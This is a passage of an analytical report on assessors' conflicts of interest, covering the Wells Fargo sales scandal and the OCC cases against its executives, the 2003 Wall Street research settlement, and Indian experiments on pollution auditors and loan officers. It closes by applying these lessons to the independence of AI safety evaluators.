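Loughlin testified that he first heard of the thresholds in April 2015 and found the idea "troubling". The OCC found that Russ Anderson also failed to disclose them to its examiners that year. She replied that nobody had asked about them, and that she had discussed them with the OCC in 2013.

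### Individual offenders and the goals they shared

When Wells Fargo confirmed that an employee had cheated, it usually dismissed that person and closed the case. Its directors wrote that it generally did so without asking what had caused the conduct or whether managers had contributed to it. John Stumpf, the chief executive, invariably blamed a few bad employees. In December 2013 Susan Nelson, a human resources manager, complained to Russ Anderson that their meetings covered the same issues with "different names again and again".

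Russ Anderson also edited a risk memo from the audit department, changing "repeat sales offenders" to "second time training notifications" and deleting the text under the heading "root cause". Her edits didn't change the number of cases, but they made the cases look less serious and removed the part of the memo most likely to lead a reader to see the sales goals as the cause.

Russ Anderson still maintains that the problem was limited. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she points out that 5,300 dismissals over five years come to less than one per branch per year, and argues that few sales organisations could do as well. Her arithmetic is correct (the rate is about one per branch every six years). But the bank's own criteria and thresholds limited how many employees it caught, so a less thorough search would have produced an even lower rate.

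### What reached the board

In April 2014 Russ Anderson and her colleagues told the bank's risk management committee, a group of senior managers, that the Community Bank dismissed 1,000 to 2,000 people a year, or 1% to 2% of its workforce, for sales misconduct. Executives outside her reporting line therefore had this alarming figure more than two years before the scandal broke, so her silence cannot fully explain the bank's slow response.

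For the same meeting, she controlled what people outside the Community Bank could read. When a colleague asked her team to include what was not working in the bank's existing practices, she replied that she would rather cover this verbally because the slides were "subject to the regulators review". At the meeting she told the committee that controls were adequate, and she later admitted that she had not covered what was failing. She also did not mention that the bank had paused its search for simulated funding. She testified that she also kept the slides short because she feared the consequences for herself if hurried, poorly checked material turned out to be wrong.

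A year later, OCC examiners asked how many people the bank had dismissed. They were first told of 30, and later of another 160. Weeks earlier, Russ Anderson had agreed in an email that the figure for 2013 alone was about 1,000 to 1,200. She testified that the OCC already had the information and that she therefore could not have hindered its examination. The OCC also accused her of getting dismissal figures removed from a May 2015 memo for a board committee.

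The directors said the board learned of the roughly 5,300 dismissals only through the settlements of September 2016. They wrote that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had kept the numbers from the board, probably to fix the problem on their own terms rather than to encourage cheating. If so, their motive was common among managers, and Russ Anderson could have believed she was acting in the bank's interest.

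The board did have some warning. The directors accept that management told them in 2014 that sales practices were a noteworthy risk. James Richards, who ran the bank's financial crimes department, testified that he once told the board's audit committee that the Community Bank was dismissing 14 employees every business day. Russ Anderson was irritated and told him the statistic lacked context. That rate comes to about 3,500 a year, well above the bank's figures for sales misconduct, so it probably included dismissals for other offences. Still, the number could have led the committee to ask for more information.

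### The share of accounts that customers funded

The bank had another measure of the problem that did not depend on complaints or how anyone classified them. Customers who want a new account normally put money into it. The directors' consultants calculated the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. The rate fell steadily from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It recovered after the sales goals began to grow more slowly, and by 2016 it was above 95%.

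An account can be empty without being fake, because customers change their minds and employees can talk people into accounts they do not need without forging anything. Employees could also game the funding rate through simulated funding, which made unwanted accounts look funded. That would have made the fall in the rate look smaller than it was, and could have made the recovery look better. The rate therefore gave the bank reason to investigate, but could not be used to count offences.

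The consultants did their analysis after the scandal, but the bank had already been collecting data on whether new accounts were funded. From April 2012 it graded branches with a "quality of sales report card" that included funding. According to the OCC, an employee could leave 25% of new accounts unfunded and still receive an acceptable score. The directors add that the Community Bank's leaders tolerated low-quality accounts as a by-product of selling, and feared that stricter rules would also reduce sales of products that customers used.

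The evidence for the later years also conflicts. The directors reported that allegations and the resulting departures fell steadily after late 2013, as the funding rate rose. The OCC, noting that hotline reports rose in 2015 and dismissals rose in 2016, was not persuaded that misconduct had fallen overall. The team's rules and the attention paid to the problem both changed in these years, so case counts cannot show whether misconduct fell.

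### Pressure mattered more than bonuses

The directors' lawyers reviewed more than 1,000 investigations of dismissed employees, and the directors concluded that those who broke the rules most often cited sales pressure. Pay also contributed, mainly because it rewarded sales too heavily compared with service. In a 2004 internal investigation, almost every employee involved said they had cheated to keep their job. In 2012 one employee wrote to Tolstedt that management had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level.

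These explanations come from employees whom the bank had caught or who feared for their jobs, and pressure is a more sympathetic excuse than greed. A senior executive who read 19 hotline complaints in 2016 thought that at least half involved both. Bonuses and threats also came from the same sales goals, so the two motives are hard to separate. But the employees' account fits the behavior of some managers in Los Angeles and Arizona, who called subordinates several times a day to check their sales.

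There is even less evidence about Russ Anderson's own pay. The OCC's lawyers argued that she gained from her conduct because her pay was tied to the bank's profits, the kind of link that rules on pay for control functions try to weaken. They also argued that her conduct had let her keep her job. Michael Hsu, the acting comptroller, rejected both arguments for lack of evidence, though he ruled against her on almost everything else. He had to decide whether she had actually gained from misconduct, which is harder to prove than whether the prospect of a reward, or of Tolstedt's displeasure, had influenced her judgment.

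### The auditors' separate line

Julian reported mainly to the board, not to Tolstedt. Despite this formal independence, Hsu found in the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on the auditors Julian and McLinko that audit had not caught what the Community Bank's own risk staff played down. He concluded that both men knew of the misconduct and the harm it could do, but failed to plan audits that would detect and document it, and failed to escalate what they knew. He held that monitoring the business was no substitute for testing its controls. He also found that Julian had left three risk events out of his recommendations on incentive pay for 2016, and that McLinko had failed to stay independent of the Community Bank.

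Julian rejects this. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he says that he fully performed his duties and that the OCC blamed him to hide its poor work. The OCC acknowledged in 2017 that it failed to take timely and effective action after finding significant problems with the bank's sales practices. One of its examiners wrote in May 2015 that management was the issue and that audit had provided satisfactory coverage. But Julian wrote to a colleague in September 2016 that he didn't think his department had tested certain sales activity. He also testified in 2018, "I'm not saying that Audit did enough," though he now stresses that he was speaking with hindsight.

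Whoever is right about Julian, the misconduct continued for years while the chief auditor reported to a board committee. A reporting line affects who can punish an auditor for an unwelcome finding, but it doesn't determine which controls the auditor tests or reveal facts the business withholds. Julian also sat with Tolstedt on the committee of the bank's most senior executives, and Wells Fargo's directors described a culture in which control functions deferred heavily to the business units. An auditor can defer in the same way even when no single business controls the auditor's pay or promotion.

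### Charges, findings and settlements

The OCC charged Tolstedt, Russ Anderson, Julian, McLinko and the general counsel in January 2020. Tolstedt and the general counsel settled, and the other three went to a 38-day hearing before Christopher McNeil, an administrative judge. He recommended much higher penalties than the OCC had first sought. The OCC (2025) announced Hsu's decisions on 14 January, and all three appealed to federal courts.

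| | Sought in January 2020 | Imposed in January 2025 | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson | $5 million and an industry ban | $10 million and an industry ban | no fine and no ban (October) |
| Julian | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 (April) |
| McLinko | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 (April) |

The OCC (2025) announced the auditors' settlements on 25 April. Neither man admitted wrongdoing, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Russ Anderson signed the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) on 15 October, and the OCC signed it a week later. She admitted none of the allegations or findings. The order replaced the penalty and the ban, and under its terms it cannot be read as a judgment on the merits. She may work in banking again if she shows the order to her employer's chief executive or president. Banking Dive reported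 that the OCC had found she encouraged staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge, but this is not among the findings the OCC listed in January. Those findings concerned her failure to challenge the sales goals and to control and report the misconduct, as well as what she told examiners.

Only Tolstedt faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to one count of obstructing a bank examination, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation, including six months of home confinement.

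Both sides claim that the settlements support them. Russ Anderson told American Banker that the fall from $10 million to zero "tells you everything you need to know", and her lawyers called the hearing the most unfair they had experienced. Julian complains that McNeil excluded evidence of what the OCC had known. The OCC insists that all its actions were warranted. McNeil, now retired, suspects that the agency settled because it did not expect the appeals courts to support it. Those courts had been narrowing the powers of agencies' in-house judges, so the OCC might have lost without any court deciding whether the bank's risk officer and auditors had done their jobs.

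## Wall Street analysts and the 2003 research settlement

Researchers can often check stock analysts' judgments against the right answer. Investigators at Boeing and Wells Fargo documented a good deal of pressure, but they could rarely check disputed judgments this way. An analyst at a brokerage house or investment bank forecasts a company's earnings and recommends that investors buy, hold or sell its shares. The company later reports its actual earnings, so anyone can score the forecast and usually compare it with forecasts of the same number by analysts at rival firms.

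Analysts also have a conflict of interest. Their employers earn fees from the companies the analysts judge, especially for underwriting (managing the sale of a company's new shares to investors). A bank that wants this work has a reason to please the company's managers. It also earns commissions when clients trade, and optimistic research brings in buyers. But fund managers may stop listening to an analyst who is often wrong, and research directors at brokerage houses argue that accuracy therefore matters to an analyst's career.

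### Which analysts moved up

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested both claims on about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses who forecast US companies' earnings between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked job moves. Each year they classed ten houses as high-status, using a magazine's poll of fund managers. Analysts at these houses earned substantially more, so Hong and Kubik counted moving to one as a good career outcome and leaving one for a lower-status house as a bad one.

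To measure accuracy, Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts covering each stock by how far their forecasts missed the reported earnings, and converted the ranks to scores from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Ranking within each stock meant that nobody scored badly just for covering companies that are hard to predict. An analyst's optimism score was the share of their forecasts that were higher than the average of the other analysts' forecasts for the same stock. Hong and Kubik averaged both scores over three years, then estimated how each affected the chance of a move the following year, allowing for experience, employer, and the number and type of stocks covered. They also held accuracy constant when testing optimism.

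| Analyst's three-year record | Moving up to a high-status house | Moving down from one |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 52% less likely | 62% more likely |
| Most accurate tenth | 41% more likely | no clear effect |
| Most optimistic tenth, accuracy held constant | 90% more likely | 38% less likely |
| Least optimistic tenth, accuracy held constant | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Accuracy helped analysts' careers, as the research directors said, but so did optimism. The 90% increase applies to a small chance. In an average year, 2.7% of analysts with enough experience to have a score moved up from a lower-status house, so the most optimistic tenth had a chance of about 5%. The estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the true effect could be much smaller. The evidence that optimism protected analysts from moving down is stronger.

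Brokerage houses seem to have rewarded analysts who were unusually optimistic, but Hong and Kubik found no clear penalty for those who were more pessimistic than average. An analyst could therefore have felt no threat and still have seen optimistic colleagues get the better jobs.

The pattern was stronger among analysts who covered companies their own house had recently taken public. For an analyst who covered no such companies, a very poor accuracy record raised the yearly chance of moving down by about 6 percentage points. If they made up 5% of the analyst's stocks, the increase was about 2 points smaller, and optimism reduced the chance of moving down by about 3 points more than it did for other analysts. Both results are only suggestive, because they are significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Optimists at lower-status houses, which did little underwriting, also moved up.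 Hong and Kubik concluded that houses rewarded analysts for promoting stocks in general, and that reformers who looked only at underwriting might be taking too narrow a view.

The penalty for inaccuracy also fell during the stock boom of 1996 to 2000. Being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points from 1986 to 1995, but by only 4.6 points during the boom, although this difference too is significant only at the 10% level. If the result is right, brokerage houses cared less about accuracy during the boom, when promoting stocks was most profitable.

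Hong and Kubik's study is stronger evidence about promotion than Boeing's surveys of perceived pressure. It used forecasts and job moves that analysts had made for other reasons, and it could distinguish optimism from accuracy. Hong and Kubik cite an earlier survey in which about 30 investment professionals blamed analysts' optimism on conflicts of interest, but that survey cannot show who got the better jobs.

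The study did not assign optimism to analysts at random, so the optimists may have had other qualities that employers wanted. Hong and Kubik point out that it takes skill to write an optimistic report that investors find credible. Many of the moves were also hires by a new employer, not promotions by the old one. And the results do not show that any analyst raised a forecast in the hope of a better job.

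But rewards like these could still bias research through the selection of analysts. Press accounts cited by Hong and Kubik describe an example at Merrill Lynch. Jonathan Cohen, who valued technology companies conservatively, left, and the bank hired Henry Blodget, who was more willing to accept company managers' projections.

Inexperienced analysts also had a reason to stay close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that they were more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even when those forecasts were equally accurate.

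### What the settlement required

In 2001 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Merrill Lynch and Blodget. State and federal regulators reached a settlement with ten large investment banks in 2003, and two more joined later. The twelve paid more than $1.4 billion, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014).

The settlement required the banks to give research and investment banking separate reporting lines and budgets, and barred them from basing analysts' pay on investment banking revenue. A firewall restricted communication between the two sides, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). Each bank also had to set up a committee to review every change in a recommendation before publication, according to Piorkowski (2024).

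The settlement did not cover other brokerage houses. New industry-wide rules, also meant to separate research from banking, applied to them as well as to the twelve firms that settled. Researchers could therefore compare firms that regulators had punished and reorganised with firms that only had to follow the general rules.

### Ratings after 2003

The mix of ratings changed quickly. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that many brokerage houses replaced their five-level rating scales with three levels. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Overall, the ratings became less informative, so by this account the reforms reduced bias without making the ratings more useful.

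Kadan and colleagues also found that analysts whose employers had banking ties to a company were no longer more likely to rate it optimistically, but were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically. A reader who counted only the "buy" ratings would have wrongly concluded that the conflict of interest was gone.

Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, describes a study with Corwin and Stegemoller that separates the twelve banks from the rest. They measured how far each recommendation made between 1998 and 2009 was above or below the median recommendation of all analysts covering the stock. They then compared analysts whose employers had banking ties to the company with those whose employers had none. A gap between the two groups is a sign of bias, since both are rating the same stock.

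Before the settlement, the gap existed both at the twelve banks that settled and at other banks. Afterwards it shrank by as much as 81% at the twelve and had disappeared by the end of the period, but it remained strong at the others. Larocque and her co-authors conclude that the general rules were largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement. Their finding is less favourable to the rules than that of Kadan and colleagues, perhaps because Larocque's team also counted bond issues and merger advice as banking ties, while earlier studies had mostly looked at share sales.

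The remaining bias at the twelve banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while their replacements showed none. At the other banks, old and new analysts were equally affected by their employers' ties. Larocque suggests that the twelve banks changed their culture, hiring or training, which fits the idea that selection matters as well as pressure on individuals.

A comparison with other countries also suggests that the settlement had an effect. In *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, Wu, Wilson and Wu studied analysts whose employers had ties to companies involved in mergers. Over 180 days, these analysts' optimism fell more in the United States than abroad, but the evidence over 90 days was mixed. A worldwide loss of enthusiasm after the internet bubble could not by itself explain a larger fall in the United States.

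None of these studies can show which part of the settlement worked. The twelve banks changed their reporting lines, budgets and pay rules at about the same time, and they had also just paid large penalties and knew regulators were watching. Larocque and her co-authors attribute the fall to a higher expected cost of publishing biased research, which could come from the threat of punishment as much as from the new structure. A company that copied the structure without the threat might get a smaller effect. Experiments that vary only how assessors are paid can isolate the effect of pay.

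### Pressure by other routes

The settlement dealt with analysts' current employers but not with their incentive to please future ones. In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu studied analysts who cover banks and may therefore rate a potential employer. These analysts favoured banks that might hire them, more so after the settlement than before. Those with a stronger bias were also more likely to move to a better job. A bank cannot remove this incentive by reorganising its own research department, because the reward comes from other employers.

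After the settlement, analysts began widely labelling their best ideas "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that these companies were more likely than ordinary "buy" recommendations to be clients of the analyst's bank, but they were also better investments. Bad top picks were more likely than good ones to reflect the bank's interests, and they hurt the careers of the analysts who made them. Institutional investors, unlike retail investors, could tell good picks from bad.

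The settlement did not cover every conflict of interest. Mola and Guidolin (2007) found that between 1995 and 2003 analysts gave more favourable ratings to stocks that their own firm's mutual funds held, and that the ratings rose with the size of the holding. The pattern held after they accounted for investment banking ties. Almost all of their data predate the settlement, so they found a separate source of bias, not a reaction to the new rules.

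### Did investors lose research?

Investment banking had helped to pay for research, so separating the two could be expected to reduce the supply of research. Mark Uyeda, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that there has been much less Wall Street research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies, and that this is no coincidence. He does not estimate how much of the decline the settlement caused, and he also points to later European and British rules that made research more complicated to sell. His claim is plausible, but the decline is weak evidence that the settlement was responsible, because several regulations changed over the same two decades.

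The settlement may also have led some analysts to leave. Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* presents research on leading analysts who moved to investment funds afterward. If the best-paid analysts had relied on banking revenue for their pay, a ban on that funding would have made such moves more attractive.

Other suppliers filled part of the gap. IR Impact lists independent research firms, expert networks and sponsored research among the businesses that grew. The company under review pays for sponsored research, so some of the replacement research had a conflict of interest as direct as the one the settlement was meant to remove.

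### The rules in 2026

The settlement is largely over. A court relaxed some of its terms in 2010. In June and December 2025, the banks still covered asked to end the remaining restrictions, and the SEC consented on 5 December, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Each bank had its own case, and a judge had to approve the changes. A court record published by NYU Law (2025) shows that a federal judge granted Morgan Stanley's request on 16 December.

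The industry-wide rules still apply. The main one is Rule 2241, which FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, adopted in 2015 to manage conflicts between research and investment banking. A separate SEC regulation requires analysts to certify that their published views are their own and to disclose any pay tied to a specific recommendation. FINRA has punished violations. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* lists a $2.5 million fine for Deutsche Bank, one of the twelve settling firms, over failures of disclosure and supervision.

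FINRA may soon loosen these research rules. It held a roundtable on them in January 2026. Early that year, Colby's *A Progress Update on Rule Modernization* listed no completed or filed change to them. FINRA's latest policy agenda includes plans to "streamline" them, with further steps in the last quarter of 2026 or later.

Uyeda argues that Rule 2241 protects investors as well as the settlement did and is easier to update. Larocque's results cast some doubt on this, because the general rules of 2003 had little effect at banks outside the settlement. But her data end in 2009, six years before FINRA adopted Rule 2241, so they can't be used to test that rule. Releasing the banks from the settlement creates a useful test of what reduced the bias. If hiring and culture reduced it, the improvement may last, but if the restrictions or the fear of punishment did, recommendations for banking clients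 should gradually rise again.

### Forecasts of earnings and judgments about rare harms

An analyst learns within about a year whether an earnings forecast was right, and so does every potential employer. This limits how much analysts can gain from optimism, because very inaccurate ones are more likely to lose good jobs. An AI evaluator who judges the risk of a rare disaster faces no such test. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the true figure is 1 in 100. There is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the evaluator will appear to have been right the whole time. Even an employer who wanted to promote accurate evaluators would have little evidence of who they were, so a preference for agreeable ones could face less of a check than it did on Wall Street.

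Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that investors recognised analysts' conflicts and discounted their opinions accordingly, even during the bubble. They could do this because they knew which banks had ties to a company and could read several analysts on the same stock. Users of AI models mostly cannot protect themselves this way, because the public sees few competing measurements of an unreleased model and often cannot see how the developer reached its own.

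The comparison may also exaggerate the danger. Brokerage houses used analysts' reports to sell shares, so an enthusiastic analyst brought in revenue directly. A developer uses safety evaluations mainly to decide what to do with a model, and wrongly judging a model safe can seriously harm the developer. It still gains from an early launch, but it has less use than a brokerage did for an evaluator who is mainly good at persuasion.

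Some AI safety judgments can be scored much like analysts' earnings forecasts. If evaluators report that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, a back-check of their work can prove them wrong. But a developer can choose not to commission a back-check, whereas a listed company has to publish its earnings regardless of what the analysts' employers want.

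## Experiments on auditors and loan officers

The Wall Street settlement changed too many things at once to show the effect of pay alone. Experiments can come closer by assigning assessors to different arrangements at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Economists have run such experiments in India on pollution auditors and on bank loan officers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

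In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system ordinarily worked. The factory chose an audit firm, paid it, and could hire a more lenient one the next year. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator.

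The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and lab work at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

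The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

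Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of factories under the ordinary arrangement, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point. The rows on all pollutants use the researchers' regression estimates. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
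| All readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors passed many readings that should have failed. Only 7% of the auditors' dust readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the back-checks. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, and the back-checks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if factories were cleaning up only as far as the law requires.

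The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors don't win favor with a client by making it look dirtier than it is, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that they found it easier to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document an excellent result. Auditors probably falsified some readings to save effort rather than to please the factory.

The new arrangement reduced the gap by about 80%, though the auditors still reported too many dust readings just under the limit. At least part of the improvement came from individual firms changing how they reported, rather than from better auditors taking over the work. Several firms had clients under both arrangements in the same year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new one. When the researchers measure each reading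 against its back-check, the comparison within firms also suggests more accurate reporting, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. At the Wall Street banks that settled, by contrast, much of the improvement came from new analysts replacing old ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was close to zero. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated difference roughly in half.

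The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. Factories slightly over the limit probably had little reason to clean up, since they were unlikely to face severe penalties even if auditors reported their pollution accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

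### Which part of the package worked

Every factory in the new arrangement received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show what effect random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have had alone. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings without back-checks, and could still win clients through a reputation for leniency without random assignment. They also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

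Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more pollution than the others from the start, before accuracy affected their pay. Their reported levels then drifted down during the first year, probably because factories were cleaning up, and jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. The ordinary group's reported levels did not jump. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made reports more accurate, but acknowledge that this part of the evidence is not experimental. At the start of the second year, the researchers also reassigned auditors to factories and showed the auditors how the accuracy formula scored their earlier readings, and either change could have contributed to the jump.

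The formula averaged across pollutants the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still look accurate.

The evidence on back-checks alone is more tentative. At factories under the ordinary arrangement, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately. At the other factories, where back-checks had been routine for nearly two years, a recent one made no difference. One would expect this if auditors respond to the risk of a check and had already allowed for it where they knew about it.

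The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors and back-checkers might start to collude, as the researchers themselves warn.

### Loan officers and the loans they approved

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) tested how pay affects loan officers. They recruited just over 200 from several Indian banks, half of them with at least ten years of experience. The officers judged real applications for small business loans that another bank had already processed, so the researchers knew what had happened to each one. Each session had six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the bank had turned down. The officers did not know this mix.

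The researchers randomly varied the pay scheme from session to session. Amounts in the table are in rupees per file, and the officers' median wage was about 125 rupees an hour. The last two columns are simple averages.

| Scheme | Approve a loan that is repaid | Approve a loan that defaults | Decline | Share of all files approved | Share of defaulting loans declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | 28% |
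| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% | 39% |
| Approval bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% | 19% |

The schemes differ in how confident an officer must be of repayment before approving a loan pays better than declining it. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the borrower will repay. Under the baseline, approving pays better when 20*p* is more than 10, so *p* must be above one half. Under the penalty scheme, 50*p* must be more than 100(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two thirds. Under the approval bonus, an officer who cares only about money should approve every loan.

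Cole and colleagues estimate that the approval bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between officers and between loans. Approvals rose for good and bad loans alike, so the officers became more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. The penalty scheme hardly reduced approvals overall, but it raised the bank's profit per approved loan by about $150 to $175, depending on the method. The evidence that it reduced approvals of bad loans is weaker. One estimate is a fall of 11 percentage points, but the estimate that adjusts for differences between officers and between loans is a fall of 6 points and is not statistically significant.

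Officers still declined 16% of files under the approval bonus, although each refusal cost them the equivalent of about ten minutes' wages. Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers cared about their careers or reputations. Professional habit could have had the same effect. This restraint could be weaker in a real bank, where a manager might reward approvals for years, or stronger, since an officer there can lose their job over a bad loan.

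The experiment is strong evidence about decisions made in a session of about an hour, for modest sums, on loans that could no longer harm anyone. Other research suggests that approval bonuses have an effect outside such settings too. Cole and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and Ben-David of a US bank that changed how it paid its loan officers. Rewarding them for volume led to more risk-taking and worse loan performance. The study looked at real lending, although the bank did not assign pay at random.

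### Approvals changed more than risk ratings

For each file, the officers also rated the applicant's credit risk from 0 to 100, with higher ratings for safer loans. The researchers told them that the ratings did not affect their pay and that staff would never review the ratings. If pay distorts only what people decide, officers under the approval bonus should approve more loans but rate them as before. If it also distorts what they believe, the ratings should rise too.

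Cole and colleagues claim that it does both, and that officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive pay. Their results give this claim little support. In one estimate, the approval bonus raised ratings by 0.145 standard deviations, or about 2 points out of 100, significant only at the 10% level. When they adjusted for constant differences between officers and between loans, the effect fell to 0.006 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point. This second estimate is much more precise and comes closer to comparing the same officer on the same loan. Its margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 1.5 points. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 0.3 standard deviations, about twice the larger estimate.

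The safest conclusion is that pay changed approvals and may not have changed the ratings. This is good news for anyone designing an assessment process, because officers might still rate risk honestly if their pay doesn't depend on the rating, even when pay distorts their decisions. But a bank that used the ratings to justify approvals would give its officers a reason to inflate them. The experiment deliberately removed that reason, so it cannot show how honestly officers would rate risk if they had it.

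### Delayed pay and differences between officers

Banks usually have to wait to see whether a loan performs. To test the effect of waiting, the researchers paid some officers three months late, in sessions where officers had to pay to see parts of each file. The penalty scheme led officers to buy more information than under the baseline when they were paid immediately, but not when they were paid three months later. Delay also appeared to make the approval bonus less harmful to loan quality, but this result is only suggestive.

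The researchers also made the threatened penalties real for some officers by giving them 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers seemed to put in more effort, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the bank's profits did not clearly improve.

Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. Under the baseline scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort looked at 45% more of each file than one at the 25th percentile. Switching from the baseline to the penalty scheme raised effort by 23%. An employer's choice of whom to hire and promote can therefore matter at least as much as a bonus.

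### Biased judgments that people believe

Loyalty may affect private judgment more than a payment for each decision does. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared the public statements and private judgments of people affiliated with someone who had an interest in the answer. The affiliation influenced judgments even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their biased assessments, because their public and private judgments were consistent. People who were only putting on a show for their side should have answered differently in private, especially when they had something to gain from being accurate.

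Consistency is only indirect evidence of belief, because people may keep to their public position in private when changing it is uncomfortable or when the reward for accuracy is too small to make them think again. The experiments also tested affiliation, so they are better evidence about loyalty to an employer than about the effect of any particular bonus.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper by some of the same authors, proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain sincere bias. In this theory, conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. One possible mechanism is that self-interest works quickly and automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. If so, telling people to be objective will help only a little, because they already think they are.

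The same bias can affect how professionals judge the rules meant to restrain them. George Loewenstein, who studies psychology and economics, heard objections to a hospital's conflict-of-interest policy and wondered whether they would seem as ridiculous if they were about another field. He and his colleagues later found motivated bias in research that included financial planners, according to Carnegie Mellon University. An evaluator's sincere assurance that their employer does not influence them is therefore weak evidence of independence.

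The Gujarat experiment is compatible with this research if paying for accuracy works well against deliberate falsification and less well against loyalty. The new payment scheme removed most of the false readings, which it should not have done if auditors can't help favouring their clients. But many of those readings were probably invented, and auditors know when they write down a number without measuring anything. Sincere bias is more likely where the evidence is ambiguous. The new arrangement also weakened the auditors' ties to the factories, while the participants in the laboratory kept their affiliation.

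### How far the results apply to salaried evaluators

Evaluators at an AI developer are more like the loan officers than the auditors, because they are experienced employees whose assessments inform a decision to approve. The finding most likely to carry over is that rewarding approvals produces more of them, including bad ones. An evaluator paid a bonus for each launch would be in much the same position as a loan officer paid the approval bonus. Equity is a less direct reward, because its value depends on much more than one evaluator's report.

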